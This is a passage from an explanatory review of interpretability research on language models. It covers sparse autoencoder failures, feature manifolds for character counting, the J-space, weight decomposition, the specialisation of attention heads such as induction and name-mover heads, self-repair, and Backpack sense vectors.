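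The same arithmetic produces a subtler fault called absorption. Every dog is an animal, so a model might represent a dog as "animal" plus "dog". An SAE can reduce its total activation by learning a "dog" entry that already includes the "animal" direction. The "animal" entry then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs. An analyst would see an animal detector with an unexplained gap, and ablating that entry would not remove the information that a dog is an animal.

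Minimising the loss also doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary. Training starts from random numbers and ends with a dictionary that has a low loss, though not necessarily the lowest possible. One run might learn separate entries for colours and shapes, while another learns an entry for each common combination and has almost the same loss. An entry that appears in only one of several dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the model has a corresponding component.

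An SAE's dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the model's own vectors. One way to measure the loss is to replace those vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4, where this was done at a single layer with an SAE of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training, so even this very large dictionary was missing much of what GPT-4 used to make its predictions.

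Circuits made of SAE entries are also not always smaller than circuits made of neurons, as Arora and colleagues showed for subject-verb agreement. This removes one reason to assume that a learned dictionary always explains the division of labour better than the model's own neurons do.

### A curve that counts characters

Both superposition and the SAE treat a feature as varying along one direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a property that takes up more than one direction. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit. Given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high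 probability by the third line.

A linear probe on the stream after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though the model does not store the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through several dimensions, somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages.

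If counts were represented along a straight line, they would be easy to decode but hard to use. The projection onto any direction could only rise or fall steadily as the count grew, so no direction could pick out counts near 42. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would allow this but take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that still lets the projection onto some directions peak near 42 and fall off on both sides.

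Representing many counts in a few dimensions causes interference, like the overlap of −1/2 in the three-feature example. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the overlap becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple calculation by compressing a ring of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions.

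They also tested whether the model uses the curve. Zeroing this small subspace in one early layer hurt predictions substantially only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt with a 42-character line, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

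A learned dictionary gives another description of the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the SAE whose dictionary had ten million entries, ten of which followed the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and at most counts two were active together. The entries work more like markers along one continuous curve than like ten separate components that divide up the counting, and points between two markers are blends of both. Similar entries appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, though some of them split further according to the width of the line. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

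They could describe the curve precisely because they knew which quantity to look for. For an abstract property with no natural scale, a researcher may have only the dictionary entries and no easy way to tell whether ten of them are separate components or parts of one.

### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked at whether two broad kinds of information, syntax and meaning, occupy different parts of the space in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

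They used about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had syntactic twins with the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". Each also had an English paraphrase and translations into six languages. Averaging the vectors of the twins should cancel their different meanings and leave what they share, which is mainly syntax. Averaging the translations should leave mainly meaning. To remove either kind of information from a sentence vector *x*, the researchers subtracted the part that lies along the corresponding average *s*:

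*x* − ((*x* · *s*) / (*s* · *s*)) *s*

The similarity score measures whether sentences whose vectors are close together have counterparts, either syntactic twins or paraphrases, that are also close together. A score of 0 means that the two sets of vectors are unrelated, and 1 means that the nearest neighbours always correspond. When the sentence vector kept its last six tokens separate, the score for syntactic twins was above 0.7 in every layer. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. The vectors therefore reflect syntax throughout the network but take several layers to reflect meaning.

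Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity of syntactic twins, but removing the syntax average made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that information about syntax and meaning is partly separable, and that syntax is easier to isolate.

They then tried two other tests. One trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's part-of-speech pattern, and the other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three vectors closest to it. These are the results for the best layer in each case:

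| Removed from the sentence vector | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its own meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Its own syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated syntax average | 81% | 85% |

Here, too, each removal mostly affects its own kind of information. But removing syntax made paraphrases easier to find, whereas in the nearest-neighbour test it made them less similar. A paraphrase usually differs from the original in syntax, so removing syntax may remove a difference between them. Only one of the two measures therefore supports the claim that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning. The fall to 10% may be partly a result of the removal method itself. After the removal, a sentence has no overlap with the average for its own pattern, so any probe that compares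 sentences with pattern averages will tend to rule out the correct answer.

Acevedo and colleagues used a separate average for each syntactic pattern and each meaning, so they removed different directions from different sentences. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 has one region for syntax and another for meaning. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the middle layers. The researchers also didn't intervene while the model was writing, so their evidence concerns what the vectors encode, not how the model uses that information.

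### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) proposes a different division, between information a model can put into words and information it uses but cannot report. The study used several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers began by finding a direction for each item in the vocabulary. If we nudge the vector *h* at one layer and position, the final vectors at that position and all later ones change slightly. A matrix called the Jacobian records the rates of change. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix *J* for each layer, and then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

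score of a token = (the token's unembedding vector) · (*J h*)

A high score means that, on average across contexts, *h* makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Each token's score is largest along a particular direction in the layer, called its J-lens vector.

There are more tokens than coordinates, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole stream. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, rather than as a fixed set of dimensions. Across the middle layers, the J-space part of the stream explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

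This small part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8", and the "spider" direction is active in its middle layers even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the vector lay along "spider" and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

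Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the spider and then computes the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8".

To test whether any other direction for the same concept would work as well, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over questions that imply the concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder outside it. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainders did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space amounts at their original values. The J-space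 part therefore accounts for most of the concept's effect on the model's reasoning, even though it contains only a small share of what the model encodes about the concept.

Counting characters shows the limits of this role. The researchers gave the model 11 wrapped passages and had it either continue the text or state how many characters a line contained. They then swapped the J-lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties. In one passage, the stated count went from 46 to 65, but when the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place. Number tokens were almost absent from the J-space during continuation. The model must have been using a count stored elsewhere, perhaps on a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

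Similarly, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was active in the J-space during all the tasks, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions that required an unstated step dropped almost to zero, while accuracy in judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability was essentially unaffected. Translation and summarising also got worse, so the J-space matters for some tasks not usually called reasoning.

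The title draws a comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes work separately in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace they can all access. One sign of such a workspace would be that many processes can use the same representation. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about capitals, languages and other properties, the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. In the middle layers, the next MLP block also amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones.

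But the researchers did not find separate processes like those in the theory. According to the theory, the brain's workspace also sends information back to the processes that supplied it, while the J-space passes information forward through the layers. It is also unclear whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as the theory requires. Some of the match is true by definition, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model will say, but their effects on unspoken reasoning still need explaining.

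The J-lens has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, and it lists active concepts without showing how they relate to one another. Exchanging numbers worked poorly in the test with 192 trials, either because the model does small arithmetic outside the J-space or because its number representations don't line up with the tokens' directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also distinguishes "flexible" tasks, which need the J-space, from "automatic" ones, which don't, but it offers no way to predict which kind a new task will be.

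### Dividing the weights

The methods so far divide up activations, which change with every text. The weights that produce them stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, *V*, and writes the result along another, *U*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

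There are endlessly many ways to split a matrix like this, and the researchers use four requirements to choose among them. The subcomponents, plus a small remainder term, must add up to the original weights. As few subcomponents as possible should be necessary on any one input. Removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each subcomponent should also do as simple a job as possible.

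The requirement about combinations is the strictest. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as necessary. To enforce the requirement, the researchers train a second network to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is for every token. They then weaken the supposedly unnecessary ones, sometimes at random and sometimes in whichever combination an optimiser finds most damaging. If the output changes, the training penalises the decomposition.

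This should also prevent feature splitting. If the method replaced one broad subcomponent with many narrow copies and marked only one as necessary at a time, some tests would leave several copies on together, and their combined output would be wrong.

For a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents. The decomposition used 9,972 of them, and about 205 were necessary at a typical token position. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, unlike the number of entries in the transcoders.

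Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the model's second attention layer, for example, one subcomponent helps form queries and another helps form keys, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. They do this in several heads at once, so even an attention head may not be the natural unit for this job.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where it gives the word a probability of 0.586. They found two main pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other starts from the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. With only six subcomponents on, the probability rose to 0.895.

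These six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't account for how the full model keeps other pathways from producing a different word. When an optimiser chose how far to switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents did much better on the same kind of test, with a probability of 0.443. The usual faithfulness score would not reveal this problem because it ablates everything outside a circuit together, so small circuits in other studies may also look more complete than they are.

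The 150 are an incomplete account, and so is the decomposition as a whole. When the researchers ran the model with only the subcomponents their method marked as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A moderate search for damaging combinations, with 20 optimisation steps, changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search with 320 steps changed it by 40. The researchers argue that perfect resistance to such a search might not be desirable, but say the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more.

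Splitting the weights also doesn't always give each piece a single function. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" is active on women's names and text about women, but also in scientific writing. The diagrams that connect the subcomponents reduce each interaction to one gradient, which is accurate only for inputs close to the sentence being analysed. How the subcomponents combine through the network's nonlinearities on other sentences remains largely unexplained, even in a model less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

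## What do attention heads specialise in?

Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single job can be spread over several attention heads. Most attention research examines whole heads anyway, because the architecture makes them easy to separate.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's four matrices affect what it does only through two products. If we leave out constant terms, and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the vectors at the current position and an available one,

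score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢ (*W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ) *x*ⱼᵀ / √*d*ₖ

output at *i* = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × *x*ⱼ (*W*_V *W*_O)

The first product, the query-key part, determines where the head reads, and the second, the output-value part, determines what it writes. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but it can use at most 64 independent directions because it passes through the head's 64 dimensions.

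An attention head can specialise in where it reads from and, separately, in what it writes. In "A report about the Impressionists", two heads might both read from "report", but one might write that the subject is singular and the other that it is a document. A plot of attention weights would show no difference between them.

Attention weights can also exaggerate how much a head copies from a position. Heads often put most of their weight on the first token of the text and copy almost nothing from it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "report" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The products are 0.08 and 0.4, so the corrected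 weights are 0.17 and 0.83.

### Early specialists and spare heads

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of heads as functional units to several studies from 2019. In one, Voita and colleagues found three kinds of specialised head in translation models. Positional heads attended to a neighbouring token, syntactic heads followed grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its subject, and rare-word heads attended to the least common word in the sentence. Voita and colleagues then trained a model to use as few heads as possible, and the specialised heads tended to be removed last. In an English-to-Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100.

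Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without training them further. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance noticeably fell, and some layers needed only one head.

The larger number in the first study doesn't mean that its model had more idle heads, because the model kept training as heads were removed and the remaining heads could learn to do some of their work. Both studies measured overall performance on particular tasks, so a head that is unnecessary for translating news might matter for other text.

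### Induction

The best-known specialised heads in language models are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If token A is followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. In one example from Feucht and colleagues, the model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears a second time, the head makes "ax" more likely.

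When a text contains A followed by B, and then A again, predicting B by induction takes two heads in different layers. At the first B, the head in the earlier layer attends one position back and adds to B's vector the information that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that follow an A, so the head attends to B. Its output-value part then copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

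Without the earlier head, B's vector would contain nothing about A, so the induction head could not find B. Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in two-layer models in 2021.

Induction heads compare tokens without using their meanings, so they work on random strings. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. But it is unclear how copying one token at a time could help with translation. "Pommes de terre" and "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, and the prompt contains no English token to copy.

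### Two routes for copying

Feucht and colleagues suggested that models have a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names. They looked for both kinds in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

To find the second kind, they built prompts from a string of random tokens followed by a name or other concept of several tokens, then repeated the string. In a paired prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the last token of the repeated string in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the concept's first two tokens, each head's score was

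concept score = average over concepts of [*P*(*c*₂ with the insertion) − *P*(*c*₂ without it)]

The insertion happens before *c*₁, but the score measures the probability of *c*₂. A head that makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w" is probably carrying information about the whole word. The score for token induction heads uses random tokens in place of the concept and measures the probability of the very next token.

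Few heads scored highly on both measures. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads in Llama-2-7b attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to gather information about a whole word at its last token.

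The effects of single heads were tiny. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, although that was about ten times as much as the runner-up. Ablating many heads together gave stronger evidence. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list, with the tenth item missing. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies, and each task had 1,024 prompts. They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

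| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | copying fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Each group is necessary for a task that the other can't do, and either is enough for copying English words. So neither group is simply more important than the other, because ablating the more important one would have done more damage on every task.

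Concept heads and token heads were less cleanly separated in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may not have fully separated because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Even in Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token words than multi-token words.

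When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, about 3% of its heads, and prompted it to copy a literary sentence, the model paraphrased the sentence instead. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropped one phrase and moved others around. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form that did the same thing, though the other three models failed to produce equivalent code. The researchers compare the paraphrasing to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", suggesting he had access to the word's meaning but not its letters.

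The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers prompted Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They took the outputs of its concept heads and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

Another group, called function vector heads, carries information about which task the prompt calls for. Inserting their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the original German word into English. Function vector heads can therefore change the output language, while the heads that copy concepts can change the word being translated. The two groups are not fully separate, because in both Llama models a single head ranked first for both copying concepts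 and carrying the task.

### A team of heads for one name

Copying is only one step in many tasks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted these into seven classes.

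Three classes detect that "John" has appeared twice. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in the two steps described above. A fourth class, the S-inhibition heads ("S" is for "subject", here John), moves this information to the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads, which attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one they attend to most. This change makes them attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

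An S-inhibition head therefore affects the output mostly by changing where other heads attend, so its direct contribution to the logits understates its role. The sixth class, negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely by lowering the logit of the name it attends to.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the seventh class by accident. They ablated all the name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers.

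Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It means that an ablation measures

change in the output = the head's normal contribution − what other components make up

If a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later components add an extra 1.7 when it is missing, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.3. That figure is a fair measure of how much the model depends on the head, but it understates what the head normally contributes. The same was true of the six neurons for "an" in Llama.

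Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, and found that later attention layers often compensated for part of the loss. The effect does not require dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network, because it also appeared in models trained without it.

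Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. The models usually made up for only part of the loss, though the amount varied a lot between prompts and was sometimes too much. Some of this repair came from the model dividing the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding, which doesn't involve backup heads. If removing a head shrinks the stream from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by 11%, including those that favour the right answer. Another part came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes and had less to cancel once it was removed.

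Before calling a head idle, a researcher needs to measure its direct contribution in the intact model and ablate the head together with its likely backups.

### Several functions inside one head

Even a head with a clear role may do more than one thing. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside the heads of GPT-2 small with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

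*W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The *u* directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the *v* directions. Each *σ* is a positive number that gives the strength of its term. If we substitute this into the attention score, we get (before dividing by √*d*ₖ)

*σ*₁(*x*ᵢ · *u*₁)(*x*ⱼ · *v*₁) + *σ*₂(*x*ᵢ · *u*₂)(*x*ⱼ · *v*₂) + …

A head's attention score is a sum of up to 64 smaller scores, each of which compares one property of the current position with one property of the position the head might read from. The output-value part is also a sum of up to 64 terms, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another.

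Ahmad and colleagues gave each term a weight between 0 and 1 to find out which terms matter for a task. They trained the weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many terms as possible. For the indirect-object task, about 9% of the terms were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. For choosing "he" or "she" in sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", keeping 3% of the terms lowered accuracy only from 77% to 75%. On a third task, giving the end of a range of years, the reduced model kept 5% of the terms, but its exact-match score was only 0.33.

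In one name mover, head 6 in layer 9, the seventh term of the query-key part separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it adds 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary", but −4.33 for "went" and −4.17 for "gave". The 28th term also favours names, and often gives a higher value to a name's first appearance than to its second. The first term gives the opening token of any text a value 20 to 25 times larger than it gives other tokens.

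Ahmad and colleagues describe these as independent computations that share a head. That may be too strong, because all three terms are added into one score, which determines where the head attends. Favouring names, disfavouring verbs and having a default position to attend to could all be parts of one job, finding a name to copy.

The output-value part of another head, number 7 in layer 9, gives better evidence of separate functions. One of its terms writes a direction that promotes "his" and "he", and another writes one that promotes "their" and "they". The model used both terms in the pronoun task. The "he" term had an average strength of 0.115 on sentences about men and −0.453 on sentences about women.

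A term's size can be a poor guide to its role. The largest term that Ahmad and colleagues list for pronouns strongly promotes "her" and "she", but it is about equally active for men and women (0.755 and 0.774), so it cannot help distinguish them. The training gave it a weight near zero.

They also tried to show that these terms control the pronoun. They replaced each term's strength with its average for the other gender, multiplied the change by a factor of up to about 20, and added the result to the residual stream after the last layer. Nearly all the predictions switched, but the average logit difference went from about 2.5 in favour of "he" to about 42 against it, far outside the normal range. Adding that much of a "she" direction just before the unembedding would probably produce "she" whatever the terms normally do.

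The decomposition always returns directions at right angles, even though a model's features may overlap under superposition. If a head uses two overlapping directions for two jobs, the decomposition will return mixtures of them. If two terms have the same strength, infinitely many pairs of directions fit the matrix equally well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each term as a meaningful function, and they tested only one small model.

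### Heads in logical reasoning

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the roles of attention heads in four larger models: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In a typical prompt, A is true and B is false, and the model must decide whether "not A or not B" is true. The dataset covers 11 rules of logic, and about half the questions require an intermediate result.

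Their taxonomy has three roles. Splitting heads attend to commas and other boundaries between parts of the prompt. Transmission heads move information within a clause or expression, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". The researchers first selected the heads whose ablation most reduced support for the right answer. For each of these, they calculated six statistics, such as the share of attention that falls on facts, and combined them into three scores. The score for fact retrieval was

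fact focus − 0.20 × attention within clauses − 0.15 × boundary focus + 0.20 × largest weight − 0.10 × entropy + 0.08 × stability

Entropy is high when a head spreads its attention widely, and stability measures whether the pattern is the same in two halves of the data. Each head received the label with the highest score.

All four models had heads of all three kinds, but this is weak evidence that the roles are real, because the procedure gives every selected head one of the three labels even if none fits it well. The counts also changed with the order of the prompt. Qwen3-8B had 66 splitting heads when the facts came first and 116 when the question came first. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only Qwen3, says that single heads often showed several patterns at once and calls the categories "idealized abstractions".

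To test the roles, Chen and colleagues ablated the top heads of each kind on new prompts and compared the damage with that from ablating random unselected heads in the same layers. Only the two Qwen3 models showed a clean separation. Even a clean separation doesn't show that the labels matter, because the selected heads were already known to matter for the answer. We would expect ablating them to do more damage than ablating random heads, whatever their labels. Showing that the labels matter would require finding a different kind of damage for each role, as Feucht and colleagues did with their two kinds of copying.

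The results for Llama and Mistral may be weaker partly because these models did the task poorly. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts where a model answered both the original and an altered version correctly. When the prompt gave the facts first, Qwen3-8B did so for 75% of pairs, Llama for 38% and Mistral for 35%. Random guessing would get both answers right for 25% of pairs, so many of the pairs analysed for Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

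### Do heads divide by task or by language?

A head that matters for one task may matter for others too. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) compared the heads that Google's Gemma-9B uses to judge grammar, check sums and check arithmetic in short stories. For each task, they allowed for redundancy among the heads by searching for the smallest set from which any ten would restore a chosen share of the performance lost when the whole set was removed.

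The important heads for grammar were mostly in early layers, those for the stories were in both early and late layers, and those for sums were spread throughout the network. Grammar and sums shared many weakly contributing heads, while sums and stories shared more of the strong ones. Each task also had its own "super-heads", with little overlap between tasks.

These sets are less complete than the word "sufficient" suggests. Chowdhary and colleagues required only that ten heads restore a quarter of the lost performance. If accuracy was 90% with all heads and 60% without the set, 67.5% would count as a success. They also measured accuracy with a linear classifier on the model's final vectors, which tests what a classifier can decode, not what the model answers.

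Tan and colleagues found that when a model has to find a detail in a long text, only a few heads in each layer contribute much to the right answer, and these are mostly in the deeper layers. They used this finding to decide which heads in Qwen3-1.7B should keep ordinary attention, which compares every position with all the earlier ones and so takes a lot of computation for long texts. They gave the other heads linear attention, which takes less computation because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, but is worse at recovering exact details. After further training, the model with ordinary attention in one head in eight matched the overall performance of a design that kept it in one layer in four. This suggests that exact retrieval doesn't need most heads, though the other heads may have adapted to the change during the further training.

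There is much less evidence for heads that serve a single language. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, tested a compressed, 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages. He switched off the 384 heads in the last 12 layers one at a time. After each change, the model answered 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 marked the answers. Some heads affected only English, some only Hindi, some both and some neither.

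With 384 heads and two languages, there are 768 comparisons, and about 38 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. One of Naufil's examples shows how this could happen. The model correctly answered that insoluble uranium compounds are more dangerous than soluble ones, but switching off any one of eight heads reversed its answer. The eight heads probably don't all specialise in this fact. More likely, the model was already close to the wrong answer, and a small disturbance was enough to change its answer. Naufil also suggests that some of the heads with no effect could be backups.

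A stronger test would choose a group of "Hindi" heads using one set of questions, then remove them together and measure the effect on both languages using another set. Such a group might not exist, because a model could use the same heads to select Hindi, English or any other language, changing only what those heads output. Feucht and colleagues changed the output language of Llama-2-7b through heads that carry the task the prompt calls for.

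## What happens when a word's representation is split into sense vectors?

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Backpack, a language model with a built-in division of labour. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to look for one after training. A Backpack gives each word several fixed vectors, called senses, and makes every prediction by adding sense vectors together.

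### How a Backpack makes a prediction

Each item in the vocabulary has *k* sense vectors, which are the same in every sentence. If *C*(*x*ⱼ, *ℓ*) is sense number *ℓ* of the word at position *j*, the model's output vector at position *i* is

*o*ᵢ = sum over positions *j* and senses *ℓ* of α(*ℓ*, *i*, *j*) × *C*(*x*ⱼ, *ℓ*)

Context affects the prediction only through the weights α. A transformer reads the text so far and computes them with queries and keys, much as attention heads do. For each sense number, the weights are never negative and sum to one over the positions. The logit of a possible next word *w* is the dot product of *o*ᵢ with that word's unembedding vector *e*_w, so it is a sum too:

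logit of *w* = sum over *j* and *ℓ* of α(*ℓ*, *i*, *j*) × (*C*(*x*ⱼ, *ℓ*) · *e*_w)

Every sense of every earlier word has its own term in this sum. Suppose sense 10 of "nurse" scores 3 for "she" and −2 for "he", and has a weight of 0.4 after "My nurse said that". It then adds 1.2 to the logit of "she" and −0.8 to the logit of "he". Removing this term lowers the logit of "she" relative to "he" by exactly 2.0, which cuts the odds of "she" over "he" by a factor of about seven. In another sentence the weight might be 0.1 and the effect a quarter as large, but sense 10 of "nurse" would still favour "she".

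No other part of a Backpack can compensate when a sense vector is changed, because only the unembedding comes after the weighted sum of sense vectors, and the transformer that computes the weights doesn't read those vectors. When an attention head is ablated, later heads and neurons may change their outputs in response.

The exact account covers what each sense adds, but not why it received its weight, because the transformer that sets the weights is as hard to interpret as any other. "Nurse" can also influence the pronoun by changing how much weight the senses of other words receive, and a list of the senses of "nurse" would not show this.

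The main model in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belong to the transformer that computes the weights on the sense vectors. It predicted held-out web text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2), but took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at predicting the last word of long passages and worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (76.3% correct against 81.9%).

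### What the senses specialise in

This model has 16 senses per word. To find out what a sense does, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied its vector by the unembedding matrix and listed the words with the highest scores. The same sense number often had a similar role across many words:

| Sense | Typical role | Examples of words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next piece of a word or phrase | "cutter" after "pizza" |
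| 7 | Associations of names | "iCloud" and "Siri" for "Apple" |
| 10 | Gender stereotypes of professions | "She" for "nurse" |
| 12 | Related words | "delicious" and "culinary" for "tasty" |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | "bridges" and "wall" for "build" |

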